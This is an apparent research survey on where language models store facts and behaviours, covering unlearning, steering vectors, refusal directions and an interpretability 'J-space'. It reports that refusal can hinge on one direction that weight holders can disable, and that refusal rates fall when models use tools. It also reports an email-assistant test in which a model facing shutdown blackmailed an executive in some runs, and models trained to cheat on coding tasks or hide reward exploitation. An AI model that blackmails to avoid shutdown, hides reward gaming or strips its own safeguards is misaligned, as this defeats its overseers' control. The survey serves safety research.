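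The second measure is how strongly the layer groups texts by language. It is the average similarity between two texts with different meanings in the same language, minus the average for two such texts in different languages. If the averages are 0.60 and 0.45, the score is 0.15, so language still affects similarity at that layer. A score near zero means it has little effect.

MUTE keeps the layers whose CKA is above the model's average and whose language score is below a chosen multiple of the lowest score. In Llama, these were layers 8 to 23. For RMU, MUTE picks the earliest layer in the region where CKA peaks, so that every later layer receives the scrambled representations. Li and colleagues then trained single layers using only English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table gives average accuracy, with German, French, Hindi and Italian held out.

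| Layer trained with RMU | Chemistry, held-out languages (%) | History and law, training languages (%) | History and law, held-out languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 47.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 65.3 | 46.8 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 67.3 | 49.8 |
| 30 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 51.5 |

Training layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge but nearly destroyed the model's other answers in the held-out languages. Training layer 30 changed almost nothing. When layer 9 or 16 was trained, unlearning in three languages carried over to the other four with little damage, and it worked about as well when the training languages were German, French and Italian instead. This is the strongest evidence for a shared site among the results on bypasses, because changing one layer blocked routes that the training never covered.

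After RMU, the model scored near zero on four-option chemistry questions. This is limited evidence that the knowledge was gone, because a model that had merely forgotten its chemistry should still get about a quarter right by guessing. The scores suggest that RMU stopped the model from giving usable answers. Li and colleagues also found that the correct answers had nearly disappeared from the model's internal states, but scrambling those states would have the same effect, and they did not test relearning.

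### Facts that form at different depths

MUTE assigns one layer to a whole subject. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single layer suits every fact, using two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One was trained on all the invented authors in TOFU, and the other, the oracle, was never trained on the 5 per cent in the forget set. Given the preceding words of an answer, the oracle predicted the next token correctly 61 per cent of the time, because grammar and context make many tokens predictable. Replacing the oracle's state at the last position in one layer with the other model's state raised the oracle's accuracy to 100 per cent.

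The oracle's later layers contained no information about these authors, so the inserted state must already have contained the answer. Kim and colleagues call the process up to that point "formation" and the rest "readout". For each token, they define the boundary as the earliest layer at which the replacement works, provided it also works at every later layer. This boundary varied widely between inputs, so a layer that comes before readout for one answer may be too late for another.

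An oracle is not available in practice, so TULIP estimates the boundary with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. It looks for the earliest layer from which the target token stays on top. At that layer, training pushes the state $h$ to be perpendicular to $w_t$, the vector that the model uses to score the target token:

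$$L_{forget} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{h^{\top}w_t}{\|h\|\,\|w_t\|}\right)^2\right]$$

A second term keeps the states on the retain set close to their original values in every layer. On the 10 per cent forget set, TULIP reached a forget quality of 0.72 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.04 for RMU at a fixed layer and 0.16 for LUNAR, another fixed-layer method. These scores are p-values, not their logarithms, and higher is better. In Llama 3.2 3B, LUNAR did better, scoring 0.37 to TULIP's 0.16.

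TULIP's success doesn't mean each fact has its own narrow site. The loss applies at one layer, but training can update every layer up to it. The boundary marks the layer where the answer is complete at the last position, which may be well after the model has looked up the fact at the subject's name. A single earlier layer could still come before every fact's boundary.

### What a narrow site costs

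Editing a single layer may not be enough to remove some behaviours. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tried to make models produce less toxic text. An objective like RMU's reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent. They then trained a toxicity probe at each of several layers and found that the probes' directions differed considerably, with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of layers in Llama 3.1 8B. Their new objective therefore makes the model's state perpendicular to a separate toxicity direction at each chosen layer.

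With this objective, changing one or two layers of Llama left toxicity near its original level. Changing three or more worked better on average, but adding layers did not always help, and the choice of layers mattered nearly as much as their number. Middle and late layers were the most useful. One explanation is that later layers can add toxicity back after an earlier one removes it. Another is that a probe's direction predicts toxicity without causing it, in which case blocking that direction at one layer would do little to reduce toxicity, even if a bottleneck existed elsewhere.

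A narrow site can also be hard to edit without damaging the model. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used causal tracing to choose layers for an editing method that replaces an answer with a neutral output. In Llama 3.1 and 3.2, the MLP effect at the last token of the subject peaked in the lowest layers. The paper reports that editing these layers seriously harmed the models' general abilities, but gives no figures. Lin and colleagues instead edited middle layers, where the effect at the last token of the prompt was strongest. If the lower layers look up part of the fact, this choice leaves that part in place.

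Their method shows another side of the same trade-off. Let the columns of $M_f$ be a layer's old outputs for the facts to be forgotten. ZeroUnlearn replaces the weight matrix $W$ with $DW$, where $D$ satisfies $M_f^{\top}D = 0$. For any key $k$, it follows that

$$M_f^{\top}(DW)k = 0$$

The layer can no longer write along the directions of the old outputs, regardless of how the name was worded or split into tokens to produce the key. This covers more inputs than a ROME edit, but the layer also loses those directions for other facts that use them, and other layers can still write along them.

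### Between the merge and the split

These results suggest that a change generalises when it is made after the different inputs merge and before their uses divide. A change made earlier may affect only one language or one way of splitting a name, or it may damage processing that many inputs need. A change made later may block one kind of answer and leave others working, as happened in Guo and colleagues' experiments when training changed how the model extracted a fact but not how it looked the fact up.

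MUTE provides most of the evidence for the first half of the rule, but its results include exceptions. In Qwen2.5 7B, the measures identified layers 19 to 24 as the region to train. Training layer 19 reduced average chemistry accuracy from 42.6 to 15.8 per cent, but training layer 12, outside the region, reduced it to 1.6 per cent with only slightly more damage to history and law. Training layer 23, inside the region, reduced it only to 33.7 per cent. The measures may have located the merge incorrectly, or the merge may matter less than the rule suggests.

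The unlearning objective also matters. With SimNPO, training layer 3 of Llama removed the chemistry knowledge in all seven languages and left an average score of 60.4 per cent on history and law, slightly higher than training layer 9 (58.6 per cent). Layer 3 comes before the region where the languages are supposed to merge. Chemistry questions contain formulas and numbers that look similar in every language, so even an early layer may have had shared features to act on. The models had also learned the same questions in every language during fine-tuning, and facts from pretraining may be less evenly shared across languages.

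Nobody has yet moved an edit from layer to layer to find where different splits of a name merge. They may merge at a different layer than languages do, and TULIP's varying boundaries suggest that the depth of the division also varies. Some facts may have no layer that comes after every merge and before every division.

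## Steering behaviour at one layer, and the case of refusal

Steering usually adds a vector to the residual stream at one layer, so it directly tests how much control a single layer gives. In most experiments, it shifts behaviour in the intended direction on average, but the effect varies greatly between inputs, and neighbouring layers often work about equally well. Refusal, the trained tendency to decline harmful requests, once seemed much simpler because a single direction appeared to control it.

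### Making and applying a steering vector

The most common recipe takes the difference between a model's average activations on two sets of prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested it on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy. Each question $x$ has an answer $y^+$ that shows the trait and an answer $y^-$ that doesn't. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference between the residual stream with one answer and with the other:

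$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a_L(x_i, y_i^+) - a_L(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this vector to the stream at the last token:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Suppose two training questions give differences of $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so that $v = (1,1)$. If the stream for a new question is $(0.5,-1)$, steering with $\alpha = 1.5$ changes it to $(2, 0.5)$.

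The recipe doesn't specify which layer to use or how large $\alpha$ should be, so researchers try many values on held-out questions. Tan and colleagues tested every layer and found that the best one was similar for most traits, and they used layer 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layer 21 of 40 in Qwen 1.5 14B.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan and colleagues measured the effect on each question separately. Let $m$ be the model's score for the answer that shows the trait minus its score for the other answer. They recorded $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of this line is the question's steerability. For small changes,

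$$m(h + \alpha v) \approx m(h) + \alpha\, g^{\top}v$$

where $g$ is the gradient of $m$ at that layer, so steerability is roughly $g^{\top}v$. The vector is the same for every question, but the gradient isn't. With $v = (1,1)$, a question whose gradient is $(2,0)$ has a steerability of 2, and one whose gradient is $(-2,1)$ has a steerability of −1. The average is 0.5, so the vector seems to work even though it pushes one of the two questions the wrong way.

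In the real models, steerability varied widely within every set of questions, and in several sets steering pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. A vector could work much better when the answer showing the trait was "Yes" rather than "No", or option A rather than B, although the training questions contained equal numbers of each. Correcting for a model's general preference for one letter doesn't help, because that preference affects $m(h)$ and not the slope. The vectors mostly still worked when the prompt contained new instructions, but less well on average.

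*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering vectors work better when the individual differences point the same way as their average. In the example, each difference is at 45 degrees to $v$, a cosine similarity of 0.71. If both had been $(1,1)$, the similarity would be 1. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) reject this kind of agreement as a guide to choosing a layer. Steering at a badly chosen layer can be worse than not steering at all. Their method scores each layer by how spread out the individual differences are, measured by the total length of the shortest network of lines that connects them. Perhaps agreement predicts which vectors will work and spread predicts the layer at which to add them.

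### One layer for all inputs, or one for each

If questions respond differently at a given layer, choosing a layer for each question might help. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) tested this in *Where to Steer*, using 13 of the same question sets and the same two models. The best layer for a question was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen. Using the best layer for every question would have raised steerability by 55 per cent in Llama and 86 per cent in Qwen, but those figures depend on choosing each layer after seeing the results for all of them. When a small network predicted the layer from the prompt, the gains were 19 and 12 per cent.

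| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability, fixed layer | 1.259 | 1.493 |
| Steerability, predicted layer | 1.502 | 1.675 |
| Questions that moved the right way, fixed layer (%) | 75.4 | 83.3 |
| Questions that moved the right way, predicted layer (%) | 84.6 | 85.4 |

Choosing layers individually also helped in the newer and larger Qwen3 32B. But in the two older models, steering still failed to shift responses in the intended direction on about 15 per cent of the questions.

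Nelwan and Wicaksono (2026), in *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, steered Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B at three layers at once, on yes/no questions about six traits, and compared all 4,960 possible sets of three layers. A network that ranked the layers for each prompt achieved 93 per cent of the best possible gain in Llama and 66 per cent in Aya. Much of the gain could be explained more simply by whether "Yes" or "No" was the answer that showed the trait. A method that predicted only this, and used one fixed set of layers for each case, matched or beat the ranking network in 19 of 24 comparisons, though finding the two sets took far more computation.

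So the yes/no effect that Tan and colleagues had already found may explain much of the apparent difference in best layer between questions. It can't explain all of it, because in all twelve cases that Nelwan and Wicaksono checked, a question's own best layers worked better than those of another question with the same answer.

Their measurements also suggest why the exact layer often matters little. The most effective layers formed a band in the middle of the model, and the steering vectors for different layers in this band were similar (the average cosine similarity was 0.65 in Llama and 0.61 in Aya). A behaviour that responds to steering at layer 14 may therefore respond about as well at layer 16, so success at layer 14 is not evidence of a bottleneck there.

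### Strength, fluency and prompting

Stronger steering helps only up to a point. For one trait in Llama 3, adding the vector at the single layer with the best average effect raised the probability of the intended answer from 81.7 to 89.2 per cent. Adding vectors at full strength to the three best layers lowered it to 73.6 per cent, below where it started. High strength can also degrade the text, but moderate strength need not. When Gadgil and colleagues had GPT-5.5 rate moderately steered text for fluency, repetition and coherence, every average was above 4.5 out of 5.

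Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with other ways of controlling a model. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

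$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Raising the strength always made answers less relevant to the instruction.

They also tested how well each method could detect a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

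| Method | Detecting the concept | Steering towards it (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Telling the model to include the concept worked almost four times as well as the standard steering vector, the difference of means. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the 2-billion-parameter model to 1.07 on the 9-billion one, while the difference of means stayed at about 0.24. A probe's direction was among the best for detecting a concept in the activations but among the worst for adding one, so finding where a model represents something is a poor guide to controlling it.

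AxBench tested only two layers per model, and the difference-of-means vector scored roughly twice as high at the earlier one, so testing every layer might have narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. Better steering methods have since narrowed it. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) learns a separate steering strength for each token by imitating the effect of a prompt, and reports AxBench results that compare well with prompting. Prompting still did better on IFEval, which has more complex instructions. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), prompting remained the strongest method on AxBench, but the new steering method beat it on tests of truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models.

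Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute the low score for sparse autoencoders, networks that split activations into many separate features. When they used labelled data to select and name the features, the results came close to those of fine-tuning with LoRA.

### Inference-Time Intervention and its 16 heads

Some steering methods choose a narrower site than a layer. Inference-Time Intervention is the method, mentioned earlier, that uses probes to pick 16 attention heads and shifts their outputs to make a model more truthful. If $o$ is the output of a chosen head, the method replaces it at every token with

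$$o' = o + \alpha\,\sigma u$$

where $u$ is the difference between the average outputs for true and false answers, and $\sigma$ is how much the head's output normally varies in that direction.

The chosen heads clearly beat random ones under this method, but the gap mostly disappeared when Wang and Veitch used the best edit they could find for each set of heads. They suggest that the first comparison was unfair because the choice of heads and the vector $u$ come from the same activations. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its vector is probably noisy too. A random head may then fail because its vector is poor, even if a better vector would have worked there.

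To separate the two, Wang and Veitch trained the edit directly, using pairs of true and false answers to 60 per cent of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA dataset. With $r$ for the residual stream, $o$ for the combined outputs of all heads in a layer and $W$ for the matrix that writes them to the stream, the edit is

$$r' = r + (a^{\top}o)\,Wb$$

Training sets $a$ and $b$, with $b$ fixed at zero for heads that weren't selected. The overall score was the truthfulness score multiplied by the informativeness score, so the model couldn't do well by giving empty answers.

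This edit is more flexible than a fixed steering vector because its strength, $a^{\top}o$, depends on the input. The restriction applies only to $b$, so an edit that writes through one head can still read from every head in that layer. Some of the random heads' success may therefore come from information in other heads. That weakens the result as evidence about what one head can do alone, but it doesn't support the claim that the original 16 heads were special. The experiment also examined only one localization method, a limitation that Lee and colleagues point out.

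Wang and Veitch conclude that anyone who hopes to check a model's truthfulness by monitoring a small set of heads needs evidence that the set is unique, or at least necessary. A successful edit doesn't provide that evidence. Hase and colleagues similarly found that successful edits to facts don't show where the facts are stored.

### Refusal as a single direction

According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026), Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that one direction in activation space strongly controlled refusal in each of the chat models they studied. A safety mechanism this narrow is easy to study, because a researcher can track the model's tendency to refuse with one number per prompt. Anyone who has the weights can also disable it easily.

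Other researchers have located safety behaviour in larger but still limited sets of model components. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced it to 50 attention heads in Llama models, and other work that found 5 per cent of the neurons accounted for over 90 per cent of the causal effect. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 5 per cent would be more than 20,000 neurons, so what counts as a narrow site varies widely between these studies.

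One reason for the narrowness may be that models learn to refuse late in training. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares versions of OLMo-3 7B from different stages of training. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and later training only rotated it. The refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the pretrained model, so it seems to have formed largely during later training.

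### Evidence that refusal is spread out

Even where one direction is enough to control refusal, other directions may also work. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can control refusal. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions with no negative weights. For example, if the basic directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the cone includes $(1,1)$ and $(3,1)$. The single direction from 2024 could be in such a cone.

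According to the same summary, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's request and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens that follow the request. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful even when it doesn't refuse.

The clearest exception to the single-direction account is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. In September 2026, Reblitz-Richardson reported that no single direction accounted for its refusals across varied harmful requests. The best valid candidate accounted for 4 per cent. Another appeared to have a far larger effect only because it made the model's text incoherent. In the same study, one direction accounted for all the measured refusals in OLMo-3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B but only about half in Llama 3.1 8B, so the 2024 result holds much better for some models than for others.

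OLMo-3 also shows that many components can write the refusal decision into a small space. At the last token before the answer, the activations effectively used only about 15 dimensions out of thousands, compared with 8 to 13 in the other three models. The strongest attention head supplied 11.7 per cent of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, the top ten supplied 45 per cent, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. MLP layers provided 38 per cent of everything written there. The model's moral judgements also appear at this token, along a different direction, so the site is not used only for refusal.

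Whether a model refuses can also depend on whether it has access to tools. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in conversation and with access to software tools. Refusal rates fell by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points when the models had to act through a tool. Much of the drop appeared as soon as tools were available, even when the models were told to answer in ordinary text.

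| Requests refused (%) | Conversation | Tools available, answer in text | Tool call requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The rates aren't perfectly comparable, because a language model judged the conversations, while the tool results depended on whether the tested model made the relevant call. Still, the internal measurements point to a real difference between the settings. A direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in one setting worked fairly well in the other, so the models represented harm in both, but with partly different neurons. In the seven models other than GPT-OSS, the neurons' contributions to the harm signal were almost identical for different requests in the same setting (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) and much less similar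 between settings (0.11 to 0.45).

Rodríguez and colleagues then switched off the neurons that contributed more in one setting than in the other. This weakened the harm signal in that setting more than switching off the other setting's neurons did. An auditor who found the relevant neurons in conversation could therefore miss some of those that matter when the model acts as an agent. The same test on attention heads gave no consistent difference.

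### Training refusal into more than one place

If a narrow safeguard is a weakness, developers could train a wider one. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links the narrowness in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to training examples in which the refusals begin in the same few ways. Similar openings produce similar training updates, which concentrate refusal in a few dimensions. One way to measure this is the stable rank of the matrix of updates, whose singular values $s_i$ give its strength in each independent direction:

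$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{\max_i s_i^2}$$

Strengths of 3, 0 and 0 give a stable rank of 1, and strengths of 3, 3 and 3 give a stable rank of 3. Labunets found that varied openings can raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to suppress. Varying the openings would be an easy change to the training data, but the evidence comes from one small model and synthetic fine-tuning.

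*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to spread refusal across several independent directions, each of which can trigger refusal alone. Earlier defences trained a model to keep refusing when someone suppressed its existing refusal direction. This method trains in rounds, and each round encourages a new direction that works without the earlier ones. Together, these directions would form the OR gate described earlier, the same arrangement that makes unwanted facts hard to delete.

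The redundancy makes inspection harder. If any of five directions can trigger refusal, a low reading on one doesn't show that the safeguard is off, so an auditor has to know about all five. The redundancy may also protect only part of the process, because if all five directions respond to the same internal signal of harm, that signal remains a single point of failure. Extra directions also might not close the gap in refusal when models use tools, since the models in that study still represented the harm but needed a stronger signal before they refused.

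## Narrow channels that form in training on their own

In some models, refusal depends almost entirely on a single direction, though nobody designed it that way. Ordinary training may produce similar channels for other computations. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in detail that Anthropic's Claude models have one. They found that a small, changing set of directions in the residual stream carries the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, and that many parts of the model read from it. The name comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, in which the brain's specialised systems share information through a channel of limited capacity. Anthropic also published a shorter account for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), and invited commentaries from experts in neuroscience,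 philosophy and interpretability.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens finds, for each word in a model's vocabulary, the direction that makes the model more likely to say that word now or later in the text. A small change to the residual stream at one layer spreads through all the later layers, and its effect on the final layer is roughly proportional to its size. The matrix that gives this effect is called the Jacobian. On a single prompt, it mixes a general readiness to say a word with whatever that prompt happens to require. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average it over 1,000 prompts and many token positions:

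$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over all prompts and all } s \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $z_s$ is the stream after the final layer at token $s$, which is the same token or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this matrix and pass the result through the model's own last step, which normalises it and scores every word with the output matrix $W_U$:

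$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

The output is a ranked list of words. Leaving out $J_\ell$ gives the logit lens, which TULIP used to find where an answer forms.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions. At some layer, each unit of the first coordinate adds 2 to the second coordinate of the final state on average, and each unit of the second coordinate adds 1 to the first coordinate of the final state. The Jacobian lens then maps the activation $(3,1)$ to $(1,6)$. If the output matrix scores "web" by the first coordinate and "spider" by the second, the Jacobian lens ranks "spider" first. The logit lens applies the output matrix directly to $(3,1)$ and ranks "web" first. The direction for "spider" at this layer, called its J-lens vector, is $(2,0)$.

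A model has more words in its vocabulary than dimensions in its stream, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole stream, but only a few are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of points made by adding a few of these vectors (usually no more than 25) with non-negative weights. This set is a collection of many cones, like those found for refusal, rather than one small subspace, so an editor can't remove it by deleting a few fixed directions.

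### Swapping a step in the reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, "spider" appeared in the lens at intermediate layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then exchanged it for "ant". Let the columns of $V$ be the two words' vectors, and let $c = V^{\dagger}h$ be the best-fitting amount of each in the activation $h$. If $\sigma$ exchanges the two amounts, the new activation is

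$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" ends up with 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and everything else in it stays the same. After this swap, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

On 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the matching new answer in 70 per cent of cases in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to use the concept before it has computed the answer. This makes it less likely that the swap worked only because the vector for "spider" already contained some of the answer "8".

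A successful swap doesn't rule out a bypass, so Gurnee and colleagues also looked for one. They built a representation of each intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained only 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of 90 questions, while swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space values at their original level, success fell to 6 per cent, so most of the remainder's effect had come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. These results are good evidence that this kind of reasoning uses a narrow channel with little room for a bypass, although the J-space swap failed on more than a third of the questions.

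A single swap can also affect several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the J-space before the swap. The model may handle small numbers elsewhere, or it may represent them along directions that the lens doesn't find.

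### Computations that go around the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages without naming the language, then swapped the language's vector for another one while the model read the question. The table shows one example.

| Task | Original answer | After swapping "Spanish" for "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
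| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway | Yes | Yes |

All four tasks depend on the language, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all of them, but only the first two answers depended on its representation in the J-space. Seeing a concept there therefore doesn't show that the model is using it there. The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. When it continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, though no character count appeared. When asked for the count, it answered 46 and numbers appeared in the lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but didn't change where the model broke its lines.

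In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space during many tasks by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words the model was about to say. Suppression over the widest band cut accuracy on two-step questions from near perfect to near zero. Performance barely dropped on sentiment classification, multiple-choice exams and finding answers in a given passage, and the model still wrote fluently. But its summaries, translations and sonnets were much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

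The results for factual recall are mixed. Anthropic lists simple factual recall as a task that doesn't need the J-space, and with the J-space suppressed, the model kept its score on MMLU, where it chooses between given answers. On TriviaQA, where it has to supply the answer, its score fell below Haiku's. Suppressing the J-space can therefore stop the model from recalling a fact when asked in some ways but not others, which is the same weakness that keeps appearing in unlearning tests.

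A model can also bypass the J-space by writing out its steps, because the text can carry intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold. Suppressing the J-space hurt performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote down its reasoning than when it answered directly.

### Capacity, depth and connections

At a typical position, about 25 J-lens vectors were active above chance, and they explained at most 10 per cent of the variance in the stream. Several vectors can represent one idea, so the number of separate ideas is smaller. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present at a time, and one or two at any single layer. When the list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words were present after the model had read the first few, including words it had not yet read, so it was evidently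 representing the category rather than storing the list.

The J-space has these properties from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Before that the readouts are mostly noise, and afterwards they show the next word. An experiment that didn't use the lens supports the lower boundary. Gurnee and colleagues blended the input vectors of two country names in different proportions. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly with the blend, but from about layer 38 they switched sharply from one country to the other. The channel is a poor example of a layer bottleneck because, although it is narrow in the number of directions active at once, it covers more than half the model's depth.

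Other parts of the model respond unusually strongly to the J-space. In the middle of the band, MLP layers amplified J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions, while the directions that individual neurons write along got no such boost. A few attention heads also specialise in copying J-space content from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues inserted a concept into the J-space and asked the model what it noticed. When they switched off the 1 per cent of heads in the band that were best at this copying, the share of correct reports fell from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not lower it. The model's next-word prediction changed at only 5 per cent of positions, compared with 2 per cent for random heads. These heads come closest to a fixed narrow site, but only for tasks that have to carry J-space content between tokens.

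### Auditing with the lens

If a model's reasoning about a harmful plan passes through the J-space, an auditor could read it before the model acts. In one test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens while it was still reading. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the vectors for such words. The share of runs in which the model said it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Its good behaviour therefore depended partly on recognising the test, though in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

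They also examined models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks. At the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests, the lens readout included words such as "fake" and "secretly", which almost never appeared for an unmodified model. These words were already common after the model had trained on documents describing the cheats, before reinforcement learning on coding tasks, so the readout may partly reflect those documents rather than a plan to cheat. In another model, trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither word.

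Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that checking the J-space is enough. A harmful behaviour that a model has practised often might run outside it, as line-breaking does, and they can't yet predict which computations will use it. The lens also has vectors only for single-token words, so "blackmail" appears as "black". An extension that builds vectors from example passages can handle longer words, but it sometimes shows the final answer too early instead of the steps towards it. Even a complete list of words would not show how they relate, such as who is deceiving whom. The early layers may also appear empty because of a failure of the lens rather than a property of the model.

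### Counterfactual reflection training

If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to speak, training it in what it would say about a situation might change how it acts there. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. They took 10,000 tasks, let the model work on each and stopped it partway.
2. They added a question that asked it to reflect, for example on the most honest thing to do next.
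3. The model wrote a target answer with the help of principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to produce the reflection, without training it on the actions in the task.

In the tests, nobody asked the model to reflect. In one set of 27 transcripts, an agent had invented a software bug, and the model had to summarise its progress. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

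Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active in the J-space. Removing 176 related vectors raised the first score from 0.07 to 0.22 and left the untrained model at 0.25. Most of the improvement on that test therefore depended on those vectors, so the method had created a single point of failure there. The role-play result is less clear because removing 63 vectors raised both models' scores, the trained model's to 0.23 and the untrained model's to 0.48. The trained model was still 0.25 better than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 before the removal, so most of that improvement did not depend on the removed vectors.

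### A different set of components for each prediction

The J-space is a set of directions that many parts of the model can write along. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead counts individual components, each of which is one MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head's output. The main model in this study has the same architecture as GPT-2 small and 46,080 components.

Each component raises or lowers the score of the predicted word, and these contributions largely cancel. Suppose three components add 5, 3 and 1, while a hundred others add 0.1 each and another hundred subtract 0.1 each. The total is 9, and the first three are enough to reach 90 per cent of it. The absolute values add up to 29, and reaching 90 per cent of that takes 174 components. In the real model, a typical prediction needed 53 components when signs were included and 23,971 when they were ignored.

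Removing the top 13 components was typically enough to change the prediction. Oskin also searched for a small set of components that could produce the same word with every other component at that position set to zero. The median size of this set was eight. Eight random components never produced the same word in 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the median set size was between 2 and 16.

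These sets change from one prediction to the next. Depending on the model, between 79 and 100 per cent of the components in the sufficient sets appeared in only one of the predictions studied. A single prediction can also have several sufficient sets. When Oskin ran the search from different starting points, a fifth of the pairs of resulting sets had no component in common. As with the OR gate, any one of these sets is enough, so a small set that is sufficient for one prediction is not a bottleneck.

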